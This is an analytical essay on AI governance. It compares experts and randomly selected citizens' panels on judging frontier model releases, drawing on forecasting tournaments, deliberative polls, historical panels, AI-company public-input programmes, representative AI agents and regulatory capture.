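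This would not deal with errors that all the briefings shared. For a new model, most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, and the developer may keep some of it secret, as OpenAI did with Astra. A panel would need access to that material, at least through experts with clearance, to learn anything the company had not published.

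## Do experts judge better than informed citizens?

A citizens' panel that could read everything OpenAI knew about Astra might still make worse judgments about the model than OpenAI's specialists, depending on the question. It takes different abilities to establish what a model can do now, to forecast what will happen if a company releases it, and to weigh the risks of release against the benefits. An engineer who can break into a web browser may not know how many criminals would use the same attack, or how much danger a town should accept.

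### Establishing present facts

Experts' clearest advantage is in establishing facts. A hundred randomly chosen people could discuss Astra for a month without finding out whether it can break into a browser. They would have to learn that from someone who had tested it, and then ask about whatever the test left out.

Some of the best evidence on how well citizens learn about AI comes from a forum that Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that it followed Fishkin's Deliberative Poll. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each of four countries and divided those who were interested into two groups. It invited one group to a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave, with briefing materials and panels of experts. The other, a control group, answered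 surveys at the same times without any briefing or discussion, so the researchers could see how much opinions would have changed anyway.

Participants answered five factual questions about chatbots before and after the weekend. One question was what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which is to present something false as fact. The briefing materials contained every answer. The scores below are averages over the five questions.

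| Country | Participants | Control group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 30% | 34% |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 35% | 45% |
| United States | 393 | 238 | 41% | 50% |

These gains are modest. Even after the weekend, only 37% of the Americans picked the accurate description of how a chatbot works, up from 30%. Chang and colleagues give these scores only for participants, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice.

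A panel that met for five weekends would probably learn more, and its members wouldn't all need to know every fact if some could correct the others. But people who don't know how a chatbot works will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI ran the right tests on Astra.

### Forecasting

In the late 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known test of expert forecasting, which found that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Tetlock recalls in *Who is good?* that 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made almost 28,000 predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 and mentions questions about the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of conflict between states. Tetlock typically asked for the probability of each of three possible outcomes,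 such as more, less or about the same. The project took almost twenty years because he had to wait to see what happened.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, takes this result to show that experts forecast badly, but better than other people and worse than simple algorithms. People often cite it as proof that experts know nothing. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, and they forecast clearly worse than the experts. This counts against citizens' panels, although the students had far less time and help than panel members get. However, experts forecasting outside their own field did about as well as the specialists in it. Some general knowledge of politics seems to have helped, while deep knowledge of one country or subject added little.

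Later tournaments identified people, known as superforecasters, who forecast unusually well whatever their profession. A doctorate in the subject doesn't guarantee this skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

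In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs such tournaments, asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on dangers to humanity, to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by mid-2025, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed equally well overall.

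With only 38 questions, the difference between one group being right 80% of the time and the other 70% would be about as large as the variation expected from chance. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected a model to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2035. AI models reached that standard in July 2025.

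The groups disagreed far more about the distant future. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their equal scores on short-range questions can't show which group is closer to the truth about extinction.

None of this tests ordinary citizens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In its early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how large these would be. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. The institute later corrected its account of one question, which had asked people to predict the panel's own later verdict rather than simply what would happen.

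On questions with known answers, the unbriefed public does worse than superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecaster once ranked second, behind superforecasters, on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. By October 2025, AI models had pushed the public median down to 22nd.

AI models have since nearly caught up with the best humans at forecasting. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A citizens' panel could therefore get good forecasts on ordinary questions from AI, without trusting its own members or a company's specialists to make them.

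A panel deciding whether to release Astra would need a less ordinary kind of forecast, an estimate of how much the release would change the chance of a serious attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a regulator approves releases only when few attackers are active, and attacks follow 2% of approvals and 3% of refusals (these figures are invented). A forecaster who gave these figures would be right, but anyone who thought the regulator's decisions caused the difference would wrongly conclude that releasing dangerous models prevents attacks.

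A good record of forecasting elections or benchmark scores is only weak evidence that someone can predict the effects of releasing a frontier technology. Neither experts nor citizens have much of a record of predicting such effects.

### Weighing risks against benefits

Dahl thought technical experts had no special insight into which risks are worth taking. Early gene-splicing research allows a rough comparison, because scientists and a local citizens' board both had to decide how cautiously it should proceed.

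In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some of them worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Most were scientists, including 52 from outside the United States, and 16 members of the press and four lawyers also attended.

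Scientists at the conference agreed that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards that matched the danger of each experiment. Laboratories would use physical barriers and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists recommended against some experiments for the time being, and agreed that precautions should be strict at first and change as researchers learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then wrote guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most dangerous.

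The Asilomar scientists showed restraint, but they were regulating work their own careers depended on. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. People who lived near the laboratories had no part in the decision.

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for gene-splicing experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and the city council halted such experiments while a board of residents examined them. The city appointed eight people to the board, including a nurse, a doctor and a structural engineer, but nobody who did gene-splicing research. They spent about four months questioning scientists on both sides.

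In January 1977 the board recommended letting P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes what was probably the most important one, a requirement that all P3 experiments use a weakened form of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The rules the city adopted also required training for laboratory workers and put technicians' representatives on the universities' biohazard committees.

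Scientists on both sides of the dispute over the research admired the board's work. The Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed gene splicing, said that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist on the other side, was also impressed, but he thought the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary and didn't think any of the other 12 sites funded by the NIH had such a rule. He said the board's requirements would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, defended the rule as one more precaution that caused researchers little trouble.

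Researchers later concluded that the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the danger, partly because the strain of *E. coli* used in most of their work can't colonise a healthy human gut. The board had been slightly more cautious still, but that doesn't make its decision unreasonable. It had to act on what people knew in 1977, and if Hayes was right about the cost, the extra protection was inexpensive.

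The case shows that lay people can understand a difficult dispute well enough to satisfy specialists on both sides, but not that they could have managed without the specialists. Scientists had written the NIH guidelines, and the board took the rule about weakened bacteria from a University of Michigan study. The board's members were also not chosen by lot, so a random panel might have done better or worse.

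Deliberative polls use larger and more representative groups, but they can't easily show whether people weigh risks better after studying them. In the Meta forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% among Americans and from 66% to 75% among Spaniards. Young Brazilians' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 points.

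The control group strengthens the evidence that the event caused some of the shifts in people's ratings of policy proposals, but the comparison has weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey, so the participants may have been unusually keen. In Germany the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions, although most of the differences were small.

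*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports another controlled poll in which learning about AI made people more favourable towards it. The poll asked about using AI to decide where to place refugees, to help welfare recipients into work and to make parole decisions. An AI company might say support rose because knowledge reduced fear, while a critic might suspect the briefing was biased. The figures alone aren't enough to determine who is right, because there is no established correct answer for how much risk of a bad parole decision is acceptable.

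Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, note that some theorists defend public deliberation events on the grounds that they produce better answers. Fishkin and his colleagues offer the method as a way to find out what the public wants. Their experiment, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in 2019 to discuss 47 policy proposals, with a control group of 844. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

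A year later, the participants had mostly returned to their old policy views, according to PolicyEd. They were still more engaged in politics than the control group, and Siu and Bradburn found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants also voted differently. The return to old views makes it harder to treat the opinions they held in Dallas as what they really wanted, though someone could argue that partisan news had pulled them away from their better judgement. For a decision like the one about Astra, a government with enough time might sensibly ask the panel again a few months later.

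### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

Even if each citizen judges worse than each expert, a large group of citizens might do well by outvoting its members' mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that each of an odd number *n* of judges finds it with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

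P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* judges are right. For three judges who are each right 55% of the time, the probability P that the majority is right is 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. For 101 such judges it is about 84%. Adding judges moves P toward 1 if each judge's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, and toward 0 if it is below. A majority of 101 judges who are each right 45% of the time is right only about 16% of the time, so a large panel could do very badly on a technical question whose obvious answer is wrong.

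A small group of experts can still do better than the larger group. If eleven experts judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often experts or briefed citizens are right about a frontier AI model.

Experts are rarely independent, though. They may have trained in the same places, relied on the same tests or taken money from the same companies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all eleven share a bias, in which case their verdict is right only half the time. Overall, they are then right with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%, which is no better than the 101 citizens. Hiring more experts, or more skilled ones, would hardly help, because with this bias even a group that was otherwise never wrong would be right only 85% of the time.

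In fairness, the same reasoning should apply to the citizens, who may all have read the same briefing. If there is also a 30% chance that the briefing misleads them, and their majority is right only half the time when it does, the majority's overall accuracy falls from 84% to about 74%.

Discussion can also make people's errors more alike. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at one deliberative event. He found that well-justified arguments between participants consistently predicted changes in opinion, which he attributed more to persuasion than to increased knowledge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift, especially when they justified it well. Novel arguments didn't strengthen this effect.

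Discussion can spread well-argued mistakes as well as good reasons. Suppose a panel of 91 people, each right 55% of the time, meets in seven groups of thirteen, and everyone adopts the view of the most persuasive person in their group. The panel then has only seven independent judgements, and its majority would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 83% if all 91 people judged independently. Discussion can make up for this if it improves people's individual judgement enough. If members shared no errors, raising individual accuracy from 55% to 60% would make the majority of a panel of 101 right about 98% of the time.

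Whether experts judge better than citizens therefore depends at least as much on how much each group's members share the same mistakes as on how much each member knows. The theorem also applies only to questions with right answers. It might help decide whether Astra could break into a hardened system, but not whether the town by the water plant should have to accept the danger.

Landemore's case for varied groups draws partly on another result, a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". It gives conditions under which a random group of problem solvers beats a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions nearly state its conclusion, and that nothing about real groups of people follows from it. Mixed groups may well solve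 some problems better, but showing that requires evidence from actual groups.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could settle much of the dispute about forecasting. Researchers would recruit AI security specialists, superforecasters, several citizens' panels chosen by lot, and a control group of unbriefed citizens. Everyone would answer the same few hundred questions about the next two years, such as whether outside testers will defeat a model's safeguards within three months of its release, or whether an attack that relies on AI will close a hospital. Where governments release models to some groups or regions earlier than others, participants could also predict what difference the release makes.

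The panels should have different briefings, written by people who disagree. The researchers could then see how often panels with the same briefing made the same mistakes, and how often specialists with different employers did.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. Adding forecasting questions to a poll like this would take little extra work.

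If the briefed panels matched the specialists, a government would have no good reason to leave forecasting the effects of a release to specialists alone. If the panels did much worse, even after the researchers averaged their answers, citizens should take their forecasts from whoever had scored best, including AI models. Equal scores for superforecasters and specialists would not show that panels can match specialists, because superforecasters have a record of forecasting well and most panel members don't.

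An experiment comparing experts with citizens could test whether each group weighs risks consistently, but it could not show which group weighs them better. Researchers could give both groups the same facts and forecasts, describe the options to some people in terms of lives saved and to others in terms of deaths, and repeat the questions a year later. A group whose answers changed with the wording would have a weak claim to good judgement. If both groups were consistent and still disagreed, more testing would not show which was right about how much risk to accept.

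Forecasts of rare catastrophes would remain the hardest to judge, because too few of these events occur to score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* describes a plan to use questions that resolve by 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over five to eight. If they do, that would be some reason to trust them about more distant dangers; otherwise, short-range scores will help little in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

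## Do citizens' panels change what governments and AI companies do?

A government or company that commissions a citizens' panel can usually ignore the panel's advice, however good it is. Some have followed the advice closely, while others have dropped most of it. The clearest examples of both come from outside AI, in Ireland and France.

### Ireland and France

In 2016 the Irish parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. Parliament first asked it about the Eighth Amendment, a constitutional clause that had given a fetus the same right to life as its mother since 1983 and so ruled out almost all abortions. After five weekends, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the clause as it stood, and 64% thought women should be able to have an abortion without giving a reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report and recommended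 allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters approved changing the constitution, and parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December.

The assembly's advice was not binding, but parliament had promised beforehand to send the report to a committee. Because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, citizens who disagreed with the assembly could vote against its conclusion. This largely answers Lafont's complaint about blind deference.

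The assembly's own effect is less clear. Polls had long shown that most Irish people wanted a looser abortion law, and campaigners were already demanding a referendum, so Ireland might have held one anyway. The assembly probably had more influence on what the new law allowed, because it recommended much wider access than many politicians had expected. The government did not take up some of its later advice, such as its 2017 recommendation, backed by 89% of votes, to tax greenhouse gases from farming.

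President Emmanuel Macron launched the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the yellow vest protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 randomly selected members had to work out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. Macron promised to put their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to turn them directly into regulations. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals, and he accepted all but three.

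The climate law of August 2021 was much weaker than the convention had wanted. For example, the members had proposed ending domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. They were not neutral judges, and a government that adopts part of a very ambitious list may still do more than it would have done without the list.

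Macron had accepted a proposal from the panel to delay 5G mobile networks until the government had studied their effects on health and the climate. In September 2020 he mocked opponents of 5G by invoking the Amish, and about two weeks later the government began auctioning the frequencies without the delay he had agreed to.

Ireland's assembly had answered one question, and parliament already had a procedure for dealing with the answer. In France, ministries and industries could resist the 149 proposals one at a time, and the main guarantee was a promise from the president, who could change his mind. These differences may explain the different results, though two cases can't prove it. Ireland's proposed farming tax suggests the same explanation, since it came from the same assembly but had no referendum ahead of it.

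### Panels on AI

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend for four days, and 40 took part. People who placed themselves on the far right of the political scale made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of participants.

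The members chose their own priorities. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance and limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. The organisers count 20 proposals, although their English translation lists only 19.

The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as the first example of a recipient. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such panels, designed and ran the process, but Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center was one of the expert speakers on the first two days. The members may well have reached this view by themselves, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But a panel run by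 an AI company that recommended more money for AI companies would attract more suspicion, and the same caution seems fair here.

EPFL cannot make law, so it could offer the proposals only as material for political debate. It published them in February 2026 and said the next step was to bring them into later debates.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" held in Scotland in spring 2026. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Some therefore had a professional interest in AI, and citizens' assemblies often exclude such people.

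The Edinburgh participants recommended that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. They also wanted a law requiring private companies to show a public benefit before using Scottish health data. Their support for an assembly is useful evidence that some insiders want one, but weak evidence of what randomly chosen Scots would want.

Campaigners are also trying to bring citizens into international talks. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and a global citizens' panel to be part of AI governance, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies, so any effect on governments is mostly still to come.

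### Public input at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) states that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the programme it announced did not cover those decisions. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for chatbot behaviour, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice. It limited the grants to behaviour because it could change a model's behaviour as participants recommended and compare the versions. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, and OpenAI did not intend to be bound by the results.

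OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that opinions often shifted from one day to the next and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One of the funded teams produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. OpenAI reported no change to a model at that stage, but it set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its systems.

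The work then moved to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to it. In August, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant saw 5 to 20 questions, with four answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

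That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, ranking them at random would produce agreement half the time. OpenAI also chose the questions and supplied the answers, so participants couldn't object to a rule that the examples didn't illustrate. And OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's more often than the text of the Spec alone would justify.

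OpenAI changed its Model Spec where participants disagreed with it, but only after an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience, refused to allow political content tailored to particular groups, and put off a decision on erotica for adults.

OpenAI had a decent reason for the refusal. Participants had ranked the answers to each question without having to consider wider social effects, and a persuasive message that looks harmless in one conversation could be dangerous if a campaign sends a million versions of it. A citizens' panel could have heard and weighed that argument, but OpenAI's staff weighed it for the participants, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they accepted the result.

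OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company is still investing in collective alignment. Staff from several departments still approve every final change.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the public's rules more directly, to train a model. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own principles. The two were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in tests.

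The public's model was only an experiment, but the exercise affected a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle from this work about respecting disability rights. The change was small, but it applied to a model that millions of people could use. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said that it had asked for feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, neither of which is a sample of the public.

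Meta's 2023 forum with Stanford (Chang et al.) was larger and better designed than either of these, with briefings, discussion and a control group. But the published results measure changes in people's opinions, so they can't show whether Meta changed its chatbots. Meta and Stanford ran another forum on AI in 2024.

| Convener and date | Question | People | Power | Main result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
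| Irish parliament, 2016–17 | Should the abortion clause in the constitution change? | 99 | Advice to a parliamentary committee | Allow abortion on request | Referendum and new law in 2018 |
| French government, 2019–20 | How can France cut emissions fairly? | 150 | Advice, with a promise to pass it on "without filter" | 149 proposals | A weaker climate law in 2021 |
| EPFL and University of Geneva, 2025 | What should Switzerland do about AI? | 40 | Advice | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office | Published in February 2026 for later debate |
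| University of Edinburgh, 2026 | How should Scotland and the UK develop and govern AI? | 99 | Advice | A permanent citizens' assembly on AI | Recommendations to both governments |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | How can the public set rules for chatbots? | At least 500 required per team | None | Ten trial methods | A Collective Alignment team |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 | Their rules trained an experimental model | A public constitution | One principle added for Claude 3 |
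| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | How should chatbots behave? | 1,545 | Advice | Shifts in support for particular rules | Another forum in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Which answers should a model give? | About 1,000 | Advice, subject to internal review | About 80% agreement with the Model Spec | Some changes adopted, others refused or delayed |

None of these exercises decided whether a company should release or pause a frontier model, and none of the conveners asked participants to. The Swiss members could have raised the matter themselves. In the survey before their assembly, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses of AI such as hacking. In response, the members proposed a federal task force against cybercrime, which would deal with attacks after a company had released the model used in them.

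The closest precedent is still the residents' board that examined gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The board had influence because the city council had authority over the laboratories and was willing to use it. A panel advising OpenAI on Astra would not have had the backing of such a council.

### Is it just market research?

The Odyssean Institute, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls OpenAI's programme something close to "market research masquerading as a public good". It points out that participants had no power and that the experiments were disconnected from OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. VentureBeat asked in a headline whether the programme was more than public relations.

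The institute also criticises Anthropic's exercise. It doubts that the participants had learned enough about the task, because some of their statements were very vague, such as "AI should be more convenient". The institute has an interest in finding fault, since its essay promotes its own rival process, but the vague statements are real and are roughly what one would expect from people who had no briefing.

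*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine people at AI companies and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The companies' most common form of participation was consulting outsiders, usually specialists rather than members of the public. The paper concludes that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

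The interviewees blamed the cost, a lack of training, and confusion about whose job participation was. Many also worried about "participation washing", or using public involvement to make a company look good. One employee of a large company recalled running a project and being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The company thought another exercise, on the general benefits and harms of AI models, had no useful effect because the discussion was too unfocused.

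Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of this was. The researchers looked for people interested in participation, partly through their own contacts, and did not reach every major laboratory. Most of the larger company exercises came after the interviews. But people who care about participation would probably know of successful examples at their own companies, and most of the interviewees could give few details.

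Groves and colleagues use the "ladder of citizen participation", which the American planning expert Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. Its eight rungs run from manipulating people at the bottom to letting citizens control the decision at the top. Consultation comes in between, and Arnstein considered it a token gesture if the authorities could ignore the answers. Groves and colleagues put citizens' juries near the top and surveys at the bottom, but this ranking gives too much weight to the method. A jury whose advice a company can ignore belongs with the other consultations, while a survey could rank much higher if the company had promised to follow the results.

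OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly reply that they did more than collect opinions. OpenAI published its participants' data and admitted that it had rejected some of their preferences, which a company doing ordinary market research would have little reason to do. Outsiders can use this information to question OpenAI's choices. The American and Colombian governments offered less to the people who answered their consultations on AI.

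Still, neither OpenAI's clarified rule on political content nor Claude's disability principle seems likely to have required its maker to give up much. The evidence of public influence would be stronger if a company delayed a profitable model or withdrew a popular feature because a panel told it to.

Advice can be binding in practice even when it has no legal force. Ignoring the Irish assembly would have damaged politicians, because they had set it up themselves and the public was following the question. A company could create similar pressure by promising, before a panel meets, to publish the panel's advice and either follow it or explain in detail why not.

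Companies face weaker pressure than governments do. Irish voters could punish the politicians at the next election, but people who have never bought anything from OpenAI can't put pressure on it by threatening to stop. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that five years of bad headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue. Most interviewees therefore wanted regulation to encourage participation. Two said that American rules on medical devices require companies to involve patients. Another interviewee warned that companies would look for ways around such rules. If a law required only a consultation, companies could easily satisfy it with a token one.

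### Sending an AI agent instead

Some researchers hope that AI can make public input cheap enough to use all the time. OpenAI automated part of the process in a 2025 exercise. One AI model looked for patterns in participants' disagreements with the Model Spec and proposed changes, and the ranking model tested whether these brought the Spec closer to the participants' views. A researcher who did the same work by hand inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI also worries that people may not regard a highly automated process as legitimate.

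Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AI agents that interview a person and then speak for them in a discussion with other agents (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). Someone who can't spare five weekends could send an agent to dozens of discussions.

Anthis and colleagues began with simulated citizens. A language model wrote life stories for imaginary Americans whose ages, sexes and jobs matched national statistics, and agents representing them held 1,000 discussions about how to govern groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Real people rarely agree so quickly about anything controversial. The researchers don't claim that the characters forecast human behaviour, and this result is a strong reason not to use the characters in place of a panel.

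To force some disagreement, the researchers had agents divide a budget among four priorities. They scored each result by how much it overlapped with what the represented character wanted. Suppose a character wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. The score is 100 minus half of that, or 80. A result can therefore score fairly high even if the group ignored everybody and divided the money equally, but the score is still useful for comparing agents.

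Across 5,947 of these discussions, characters got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. These are poor reasons for one citizen to have more influence than another. People who know how to instruct an agent would have an advantage, much as confident speakers do in person, and a facilitator would find it harder to notice.

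The researchers then tested the idea on 746 real Americans, who each tried three methods. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave an average of 7.6 to joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly. That figure comes from one questionnaire, in which agents improved on the single model by 0.26 standard deviations and taking part directly improved on it by 0.38. On the direct comparison, the improvements were 0.33 and 0.57, so agents closed only about 58% of the gap.

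None of this shows how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Each person who took part directly was the only human among four AI agents playing other characters, and one participant complained that it was hard to keep up with the bots. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans, but they hadn't tried a discussion with other humans. The agents representing real people also argued only with simulated characters, so nobody knows what a group of them would decide together.

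Participants' satisfaction with their agents is an imperfect sign that the agents represented them well. Most participants thought their agent had described their opinions accurately, but people change their minds during a good discussion, and an agent that has only interviewed them beforehand can't know how their opinions will change. In the Japanese pension poll that Fishkin described, a large majority for individual investment funds shrank to a minority after the discussions. Agents representing the participants' original opinions would have argued for a policy that most of those participants later rejected.

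Researchers could test whether AI agents can represent the members of a real assembly by giving each member an agent, having the agents discuss the same question with the same briefing, and comparing their conclusions with the assembly's. If the conclusions differed, it would be hard to say that the agents represented the members. If they matched over several assemblies, agents might be a reasonable way to consult people on the many smaller questions that no assembly has time for.

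Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where a decision depends on information that a company or government can't share. An agent could read OpenAI's confidential report on Astra for a resident of the town by the water plant, and argue for her interests without telling her what the report contained. This would solve a problem for panels that see only published material, which can't check much of what a developer claims. But the resident couldn't check whether the agent had understood the report or argued for her at all. If OpenAI supplied both the report and the agent, she would depend on the company for the evidence and her representative.

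## Overseers paid by those they oversee

A representative the company supplies could argue sincerely for the resident and still favour the company. Auditors, inspectors and regulators face the same problem whenever they depend on the firms they oversee. Capture is a shift in an overseer's judgement towards those firms' interests, and it can happen without bribery. It is one reason experts may share the same mistakes.

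### How dependence bends judgement

A firm that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If firms do this, strict auditors get less work, and reports become more favourable even though no auditor has become more lenient.

The others then have a reason to please their clients, because they want repeat business. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 a year from each of ten plants (the figures are invented). If he reports that one plant is breaking the law, that plant and three others that hear about it will drop him, so honesty costs him $4,000. If the regulator catches him lying, he loses his licence and all $10,000. Lying therefore pays unless his chance of getting caught is above 40%. If the plants couldn't drop him, honesty would cost him nothing, and even a small chance of getting caught would be a reason to tell the truth.

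Career prospects can influence officials in a similar way. An official who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason not to make enemies there, but she may also want to impress future employers by being a tough and expert regulator.

Firms control much of what an overseer can see, too. An inspector who needs a company's permission to enter, or its engineers' help to understand the data, has to stay on reasonable terms with it. A company can also give her so much technical material that she can't tell what matters.

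In 1971 the American economist George Stigler explained why legislatures might create regulators that serve an industry. According to ProMarket (2021), he argued that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers. The producers can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. If a rule costs each of 100 million households $1 a year and gives five companies $20 million each, few households will bother to fight it, but each company can afford to lobby for it. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but people now identify his article with the idea.

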